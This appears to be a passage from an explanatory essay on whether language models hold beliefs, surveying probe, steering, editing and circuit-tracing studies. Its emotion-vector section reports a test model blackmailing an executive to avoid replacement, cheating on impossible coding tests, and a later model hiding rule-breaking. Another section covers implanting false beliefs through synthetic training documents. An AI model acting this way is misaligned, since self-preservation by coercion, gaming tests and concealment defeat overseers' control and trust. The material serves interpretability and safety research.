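In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models use two directions. The general direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". True and false statements swap sides along the other, negation-sensitive direction when a sentence is negated. These directions correspond to the first and second numbers in the invented example. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two, which would explain why probes like Azaria and Mitchell's did so badly on negations.

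*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the resulting classifier identified true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. This result addresses the failure on negations well, but it doesn't resolve the problem of common opinion, because the test used unambiguous statements that people mostly agree about. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested probes on transformed versions of familiar statements, argues that representations of truthfulness still depend on superficial resemblance.

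### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the answers of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are excellent and rely entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes. Similarly, a probe can use the information in an activation to produce correct answers that don't affect what the model does.

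In 2024 the same two philosophers set out four requirements for a state that could usefully count as a belief. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should be right about most things the model is in a position to know. The model's true beliefs should help explain its success.
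- Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and extend to combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the state should work for many subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities but "false" for numbers would not qualify.
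- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

Their example of use is a model advising someone who must go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model relied on that activation.

Use is hard to test in general, because what a believer does also depends on what it wants. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things. Uniformity is easier to test but harder to justify. Herrmann and Levinstein require it partly because a state that researchers had to decode differently for every topic would not help them much. Dennett would not require it, since he does not require an inner state at all.

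Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four requirements using linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and steering activations along the probe directions reliably changed later behavior. Training probes on varied data produced truth directions consistent across subjects. They tested coherence with probes calibrated to give meaningful probabilities, and by checking whether probes trained on one dataset worked on another, and found it only moderate.

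The results on use address the problem of the uncle, because steering is evidence that the model relies on at least some of what the probes detect. The result on uniformity suggests that some earlier probes failed because their training data was too narrow. The weakest result is on coherence, where the probes of 2023 also failed. Herrmann and Levinstein do not set a threshold, and they note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes under some standard accounts of belief, such as a minimal form of functionalism. Someone who thinks a belief must fit closely with a person's other beliefs could accept all their results and still reject this conclusion.

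### How firmly a model holds a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable over time. A single probe reading does not show that they are. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth directions are sensitive to context, so whether a probe classifies a sentence as true can depend on the sentences before it.

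This sensitivity can help a forecaster. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied when models spontaneously retract a wrong answer. The models rarely did so, even when they could recognize the mistake in a separate conversation. A probe trained on other questions measured what the model took to be correct at that moment, and its reading reliably predicted whether the model would retract. Someone who knew only that the model could recognize the mistake elsewhere would have expected far more retractions.

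In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured how well a model's belief holds up alongside the other things the model considers possible. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris.

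Their probe has three outputs: true, false and neither. They count a statement as believed if "true" gets the highest probability, and as not rejected if the highest is either "true" or "neither". The stability of a belief P is

γ(P) = (number of other non-rejected statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of other non-rejected statements),

where t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the model believes. To estimate Pr(P given x), they have the model process a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and apply a probe to the result. If a belief stays above t alongside four out of five other statements, its stability is 0.8.

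Dies and colleagues tested twelve models on city locations, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. The probability of a belief alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. The models also tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same statements, though Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the statements or the method of probing could have caused this.

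They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). A forecaster can therefore get information from stability that the strength of a belief doesn't provide. But the probabilities used to match the beliefs also came from a probe, so it's unclear whether someone could have done as well by asking the model about Oslo and Sweden. A difference in averages also doesn't show how often a forecaster could correctly predict that a particular answer would change.

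Perhaps no current model holds any belief firmly enough to survive every challenge. Sokol and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* that some recent models were more stable than earlier ones but eventually gave up key commitments under pressure. Such a model might have changed its mind, or might only have stopped defending its view for the rest of the conversation.

### Believing something or acting as if it were true

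Friedman and Duede argue that current probes cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Their argument uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. Accepting something means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defense lawyer may accept throughout a trial that a client is innocent while privately doubting it.

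Acceptance can meet much the same requirements as belief. The lawyer's assumption guides what she says, must fit her other assumptions, and may concern any subject. But belief responds to evidence and should otherwise stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained to match "true" and "false" labels does not test for this difference. Friedman and Duede also repeat the worry that a supposed truth direction might represent something like "widely believed by experts".

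Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behavior in many different contexts and use it to decide what to look for inside the model. They compare this to studying flight: someone who examined only an ostrich feather would never learn that birds fly. They regard the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. Friedman and Duede want severe tests, ones that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

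One of their examples is *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue or read about it, and the researchers asked again. The models' stated views shifted considerably, and their choices shifted with them. A forecaster can use this finding without examining activations. But it does not separate belief from acceptance any better than a probe does, because a model that had only accepted its opponent's position for the rest of the conversation might have made the same choices.

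A better test would vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Suppose a model helps run a warehouse and has to decide whether a shelf can hold 500 kilograms. In some runs, the researcher could replace a recent inspection report with an old handwritten note and change nothing else. In other runs, the evidence would stay the same, but people would be working under the shelf. The researcher would record the model's decision each time and apply a truth probe to the statement "The shelf can hold 500 kilograms".

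If the probe measures belief, its reading should fall when the evidence gets worse and stay the same when people are at risk. The model's decision may change in both cases, since a cautious agent needs to be more certain when lives depend on the decision. If the reading falls when only the danger increases, the probe is measuring something closer to acceptance. The researcher could also tell the model to assume, for planning purposes, that the shelf is strong enough, which should affect acceptance but not belief.

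Testing whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion requires statements on which the two disagree. Popular misconceptions meet this requirement, but the model may share them, in which case a probe that labels them "true" could be correctly detecting the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a kind of prompt that helps to avoid this problem. The prompt describes an urn containing six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the researcher probes the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. The right probability is 0.4. A researcher could add that everyone in the room believes all the balls are purple. A probe for truth should still give about 0.4, while one for common opinion should give a figure close to 1.

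### Keeping track of what someone else believes

To process that prompt properly, a model has to represent what the people in the room believe without adopting their belief. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories like the one about Maxi, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. Maxi should still believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard.

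In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues trained two linear probes on each attention head of two small models, one to predict the belief of a story's main character and one to predict that of an all-knowing reader. Many heads carried information about the reader's belief. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than a simple baseline, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Steering the models along the belief directions significantly changed how well they answered questions about such stories, while steering in random directions made almost no difference.

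In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) added control tasks to check that the probes were not relying on accidental patterns. They confirmed that models have structured representations of other people's beliefs, and that these representations improve with model size and further training. But small changes to the prompt could disrupt them.

Neither of the two points of view in the Maxi story is necessarily the model's own belief. The all-knowing reader's view is what is true in the story, and a model can represent that the chocolate is in the green cupboard without believing that there is any chocolate. Similarly, keeping track of what each writer would assert can help a model predict human writing, so a truth probe trained on encyclopedia-style statements might detect what an encyclopedia writer would say instead of what the model believes.

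Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated how models keep a character's belief apart from the facts. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The models used the same part of the activation, a slot, to hold the color Anna believed and the real color, and a separate mechanism selected one or the other according to the question. In three models, swapping the slot's contents between questions about belief and questions about reality moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped-in color, so the slot does not seem to record whether its color is the believed one or the real one. A researcher who finds "blue" in the slot with a probe would therefore also have to read the selection mechanism to tell whether the model is representing the cup's real color or Anna's mistake about it.

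## Intervention experiments on internal states

Changing a state gives stronger evidence than reading it. A probe could have found the color in the slot that Steele and colleagues studied, but showing that the answer depended on that color required an intervention.

Researchers can also switch off parts of a model. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents plan and run such experiments, including one on a small model, Pythia-1B. In a typical prompt, James believes a soccer final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head lowered the model's accuracy about the person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while its accuracy about the facts was still 0.71. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 but raised accuracy about the belief to 1.00, whereas general damage to the model would have lowered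 both.

An intervention alone does not show what the changed state represents. If someone pushes a thermostat's needle by hand and the heating comes on, they learn that the heating depends on the needle. To learn that the needle tracks temperature, they also have to watch it as the room warms up. Interventions on language models are harder to interpret because one direction in activation space may carry several properties that usually occur together, any of which could cause the effect. A large enough change to the activations can also produce behavior that the model would never show otherwise.

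### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) both measured and intervened on internal states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, twelve on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about a desperate character had to convey desperation through what the character did, said and thought.

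The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the fiftieth token onward. They calculated a vector for each emotion:

v(emotion) = average activation for that emotion's stories − average over all the emotions.

They also removed the directions along which the model's activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors responded to more than individual words, they used prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for the higher, dangerous dose, especially just before the model's reply.

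Next, they tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which rate chess players by their results against one another. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors while it processed the activity's description. The "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

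Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors influenced the choices by steering the model while it processed half of the activities but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would then choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

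Each added vector was half the typical size of an activation. The effects of steering this strong are weak evidence of what happens when the vector is active normally. A comparison of 35 emotions provides better evidence. The more closely a vector's ordinary activity matched the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.85. Steering that merely disrupted the model would not have produced that pattern.

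### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues then used steering a tenth as strong in tests of misbehavior. In one test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that manages email at a company. Alex learns that another system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will use the affair to blackmail Kyle. In another test, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can say that it can't, or cheat with a shortcut that works on the test lists but not on lists in general.

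| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering toward it. The same change in steering for "calm" lowered cheating from about 65% to about 10%. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The figures show that the vector can affect the decision but are a poor guide to how often the released model would blackmail someone.

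The vectors sometimes carried information that the text didn't. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", its reasoning on the list task filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they steered it toward "desperate", it cheated just as reliably, but its reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion, so a reader could not have predicted the cheating from its tone.

Everyday psychology predicts that desperate people take extreme measures and that calm people don't. Its predictions for some of the other vectors are less clear. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering slightly toward "angry" increased it, but steering strongly reduced it, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage over Kyle. In a separate test of sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, steering toward "calm" made the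 model more sycophantic. In hindsight, each result makes sense in human terms, but it supports the mental description only if someone could have predicted it from that description.

### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors follow the emotion that matters for the text at each token, whoever it belongs to. In contrast, a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors mostly reflect the user's emotion on a user's message and the assistant's emotion on the reply. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Claude writes a story, and the vectors follow the character's emotions during the story and may return to Claude's at the end.

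Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. The probe picked the correct emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

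The model may still have a lasting state that these methods miss. It can also attend to earlier tokens when an earlier emotion becomes relevant, so it could seem to have a steady mood without storing one. Either way, a forecaster who finds "desperate" active at one point in a conversation cannot assume, as they might with a person, that it will still be active a few sentences later.

### Emotions or situations

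Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may represent the kind of situation the model is processing, such as an agent running out of options or one with a clear path ahead, rather than emotions. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly represent the situations. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work because it pushes the model toward behavior suited to an agent with no options left.

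Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In some, steering toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering toward negative ones made them rarer. Vectors for the emotional state "paranoia" and the personality trait "perfectionist" both made the model stop and think. But in other tests, desperation, a negative emotion, rose before the model cheated. Peiris argues that a single explanation based on situations covers all these results, while the emotional account needs a separate one for each.

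This argument is weaker than it looks, because human emotions don't have uniform effects either. Elation can make people reckless, fear can make them careful, and desperation can make them cheat. Peiris also finds it anomalous that "satisfied" became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers. A stronger argument is that an account is very hard to refute if its defender can name a new emotion for each result.

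In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what it had done. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but did not report the emotion vectors for these cases. An experiment could measure those vectors. If they were flat, a safety monitor that relied on them would miss this behavior.

Steering can have side effects that suggest a vector encodes more than its label implies. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed the behavior of models with as few as 124 million parameters, but also made one multilingual model produce Chinese text and another produce emoji.

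### Whose desperation is it?

Even if the vectors represent emotions, those emotions may belong to a character rather than the model. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that everyday psychology is good at predicting language models and compares three explanations. According to realism, the model has the mental states of the persona it adopts, while simulationism is the view that it simulates the persona. The paper defends the third explanation, fictionalism, according to which the persona is a fictional character the model generates. On this view, the "desperate" vector describes Alex the way a novelist's notes might describe a desperate hero, even if the novelist isn't desperate. Parent's proposal is different because it treats all talk of mental states, including people's, as shorthand.

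The findings about individual tokens support the fictionalist reading. If the model itself had a mood, the mood should continue when the model switches from answering a user to telling a story. Instead, the active vectors change with the character, and the model uses the same set of vectors for the user, the assistant and people in stories. These vectors were also largely present in the base model, before post-training taught it to play an assistant.

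Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this but think the vectors shouldn't be dismissed as mere role-play. The model does its work by playing the assistant, so anything that influences the character also influences the work. If Alex had access to a real email account, Kyle would actually receive the threat. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. This partly answers Shevlin's question about what takes the actor's place in a language model, since stored knowledge of how emotions affect people can guide the character's actions without anyone feeling those emotions.

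Someone who agrees with Dennett could go further and say that the character really has mental states. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that any compact description that predicts a conversation well has to mention the character's beliefs and desires. It compares a character to a "glider" in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern that travels across the grid although no cell moves. The emotion experiments can't distinguish this view from fictionalism, because both predict the same behavior from Alex.

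### Editing one fact at a time

Edits like the one that made a model generate text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome help test whether Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument about separate beliefs applies to language models.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They ran each prompt once normally, once with random noise added to the subject's name, and once with the noise but with one internal state restored to its normal value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

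Their editing method treats a table of weights W in a middle layer as a memory. Given a pattern of numbers k that identifies the Space Needle, the layer returns a pattern Wk that carries what the model recalls about it. The researchers found a new pattern v that would make the model answer "Paris", and then calculated a small change to the weights so that

W′k = v

while other stored patterns changed as little as possible. In a standard test, 99.8% of edits produced the new answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that factual associations correspond to localized computations that researchers can edit directly.

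Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that tracing results and successful edits do not support each other as evidence of where a model stores a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates that fact. But at the layer the editing method normally used, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

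An edit can therefore succeed where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. Similarly, a sorting office can redirect someone's mail by relabelling each letter, although it never stored the old address. A successful intervention shows that a change at that point is enough to alter the answer, but not that the original answer came from there.

### Consequences that do not follow

If an edit changed a belief, it should also change whatever follows from that belief. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, give Paris as the city when a question identifies the tower by its architect, and keep its answer about the tower's height. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic tests of these ripple effects, using a set of questions called RippleEdits.

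*SUIT* (2025) compared three editing methods on 100 of its edits, all about well-known subjects. Edited models were right on only 19% to 26% of questions about what the edit logically implies. For example, if an edit gives someone a new brother, that brother should also gain a sibling. The models were right on 26% to 50% of questions that combined the edit with another fact about the new answer, such as which country Paris is in. They were never right when a question reached the edited fact through a different subject.

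Even the better scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers about consequences appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical methods updated about 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also altered about 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

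These results suggest that facts in a language model are less separate than Henry's memory of his keys. But the editing methods may be partly responsible, since an imprecise edit could damage other facts even if the model stores them separately.

### Training a model on a false world

A person usually picks up a false belief from many sources that agree. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on many documents that treat a false fact as true, and compared this method with editing and with stating the false fact in a prompt. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They described a world in which this was true and had an AI model write thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They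 repeated this for 24 false facts, from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

They measured how deeply the model believed each fact in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model used the fact in other tasks. Someone who thinks that cakes bake at 450°F should program a smart oven accordingly and expect bakeries to spend more on oven repairs.
- **Robustness:** whether the model kept to the fact when told that it had been trained on something false, or when a second model argued against it.
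- **Internal representation:** whether probes treated the fact like the model's genuine knowledge.

Editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the false facts widely, but prompted models often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on documents mostly defended them, and making a similarly trained model reason for longer did not consistently weaken its belief. The exceptions were false facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so no single belief about gravity predicts both answers.

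The probe results are a reason not to rely on truth probes alone. In both models trained on documents and prompted models, an ordinary truth probe usually classified the false facts as true and the original facts as false. But the prompted models gave up many of the false facts when challenged. In Friedman and Duede's terms, the prompted models may have accepted these facts without believing them.

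Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to separate false implanted facts from true statements. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Detecting a false fact this way does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording.

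In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact that appears between special markers in its prompt. They counted an answer as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model gave in to repeated challenges more readily than models trained on a single fact.

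The researchers also checked the model's activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. The original model showed many such signs when it processed a false fact, but the trained model did not. Like the probe results for prompted models, this shows that a fact can look true internally even if the model abandons it when someone argues against it. The researchers also rewarded a model for using the fact without citing the prompt. This raised its score, but they warn that it also made the score less trustworthy, because the training closely resembled the test.

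### "Belief states" about a source of text

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief state" to mean a probability distribution over the hidden states of the source producing the text, not a belief such as that Austin is the capital of Texas. Other researchers use "hidden state" for a model's activations, but here the hidden states belong to the source.

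Suppose a machine prints the letters F and Q. In state A it prints F 90% of the time, and in state B it prints F 50% of the time. After each letter it has a 10% chance of switching states. An observer who starts with no idea which state the machine is in gives each a probability of 0.5. If the machine prints F, state A becomes more likely, with a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. Allowing for a possible switch, the observer's belief state is about 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B, and the chance that the next letter is F is about 75%. In general, the new belief state is

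η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT),

where η lists the old probabilities and T gives the chance, for each pair of states, of printing the observed letter and moving from one state to the other.

Balcells and colleagues gave six open models long sequences of letters from 40 sources like this one, most of them more complicated. After thousands of letters, the models predicted the next one well. Linear probes could then read the correct belief state from the activations, accounting for 83% to 99% of its variation at the best layer. When the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the activations, the probes failed almost completely. For many sources, the activations also contained more information about the belief state than the next letter's probabilities alone could provide.

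Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the models' activations with one that a different sequence would have produced. When they did this in the later layers, the models' predictions moved toward those that fit the new belief state. Random belief states did not have this effect. They could not establish whether the extra information influences anything beyond the next letter, and they had chosen sources that the models could predict.

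A strength of this study is that the theory specified what the researchers should find before they examined the activations. They calculated each belief state from the source and the letters. The states also carry information and guide output, as Chalmers's principles require. But they concern only which state a letter-printing process is in, so they do little to show whether a model has beliefs about Texas.

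### Competing answers during reasoning

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model knows. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The researchers tracked "Paris" and "New York" inside the model while it reasoned.

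The researchers copied an activation into a separate run of the same model, in place of the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about New York, they counted New York as present in that activation. An answer's dominance was the share of activations in which it was present, and they subtracted the false answer's dominance from the true one's. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the typical difference was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question, 0.34 when it also mentioned that New York is a city, and −0.35 when it stated the false answer.

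The researchers also strengthened the answer the model had not chosen, by adding an activation that contained it. Across two tasks, including one about what a pronoun refers to, this moved the model toward that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases for Gemma and a Llama model. A case counted if the gap between the two answers' scores shifted toward the unchosen answer, even if the final answer stayed the same, so chance would give 50%. The results show that these states influence decisions, but the percentages don't measure how often an intervention reverses one.

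Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the states beliefs because they guide behavior, and say that the model need not hold a belief in this sense to be true. The results suggest that the measure is closer to acceptance than to belief. Attributing the false claim to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post lowered Gemma's difference from −0.22 to −0.40, as better evidence should. But instructions that contained no evidence about the capital of France also changed it. An instruction to treat the user as authoritative lowered it to −0.49, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge raised it to −0.01. The measure is also open to Chalmers's objection that finding an active concept, such as "New York", is not the same as finding a proposition.

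The researchers also asked the models to report on these states. After 30 labeled examples, each model rated an answer's dominance as low, medium or high. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 42% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding an activation containing the false answer, without changing the text, raised the share of cases in which Gemma reported high dominance for that answer from 17% to 47%. This is some evidence of the accurate introspection that Shevlin treated as an exception. But the reports were often wrong, and the researchers have not yet found the mechanism that produces them.

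## Circuit tracing compared with the mental account

A researcher who changes one internal state and sees the answer change learns that the state matters, but not how it affects the answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to find the steps in between. Its main product is the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another while a model processed a single prompt. Mental descriptions often imply steps too, so researchers can check them against the graph. For example, "it chose the rhyme first" implies that the model represented the rhyme before it began the line.

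### How researchers make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method that Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers build a more readable copy, called a replacement model. They keep the attention layers but replace the components that process each token's position separately with 30 million features. These features are trained to reproduce the outputs of those components with as few features active as possible. In Haiku, an average of 235 were active per token. People then label the features, mainly by looking at the passages that activate them most.

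In a test on a smaller model, the replacement and the original gave the same most likely next token for only half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt, the researchers measure the replacement's error at each point and add the difference back in. These corrections, called error nodes, make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also fix the attention layers so that they draw on the same earlier tokens as in the original run.

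They can then calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later one:

contribution = a × w,

where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of its connection to the second on this prompt. A feature becomes active only if its contributions add up to more than its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to a feature that promotes "Austin", a "capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes −0.2. The total is 3, which is above a threshold of 2.5. If someone halves the activity of "Texas", the total falls to 2 and the "Austin" feature switches off. The graph therefore implies a forecast about an intervention.

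A full graph can have millions of connections. The researchers prune away features and connections that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically keeps about a tenth of the features and explains about a fifth less of the behavior. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

Because the graph describes the copy, the last step is to test it on the original model. The researchers suppress or add a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph implies. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of switching off the first. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later. The researchers usually tried the intervention at several layers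 and reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes a graph easier to confirm.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. These cases can show that a mental description sometimes matches a mechanism, but not how often this happens.

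The largest gap in the graphs is that they show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking that option as correct, but leaves out the step that identified 1945 as the right year. Someone who assumes the model knows the date can easily predict "B". The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature having been switched off.

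Once the replacement model exists, an experienced researcher can often see the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two. Checking this picture can take longer. Predicting "Austin" from the model's presumed beliefs is far quicker than tracing the circuit.

### An intermediate fact the model doesn't state

The graph for the Dallas prompt includes a step through Texas and closely matches the mental description. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

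A forecaster who credits the model with the two beliefs about Texas would have expected all of this, including the swap, since a person who came to think Dallas was in California would answer "Sacramento". But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. The model seems to infer the answer and recall it at the same time, so the answer depends less on the belief about Texas than the simple description suggests.

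Knowing the mechanism also helps to predict failures. Lindsey and colleagues cite studies in which models got two-step questions wrong because they completed the first step too late. The remaining layers could not carry out the second step, even though the model had the necessary knowledge in earlier layers. The belief account gives no reason to expect this error, because an ideally rational believer who accepts both facts would draw the conclusion.

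In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted the question. When the researchers suppressed them, the model asked instead about loss of appetite, a symptom that fits the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders it had also represented. The mental description "it suspects preeclampsia but is considering something else" would have been a good basis for forecasting this change. The graph also shows that pregnancy was the strongest influence on the suspected diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. A forecaster could infer that removing the pregnancy from the prompt would probably matter more than removing the headache.

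### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

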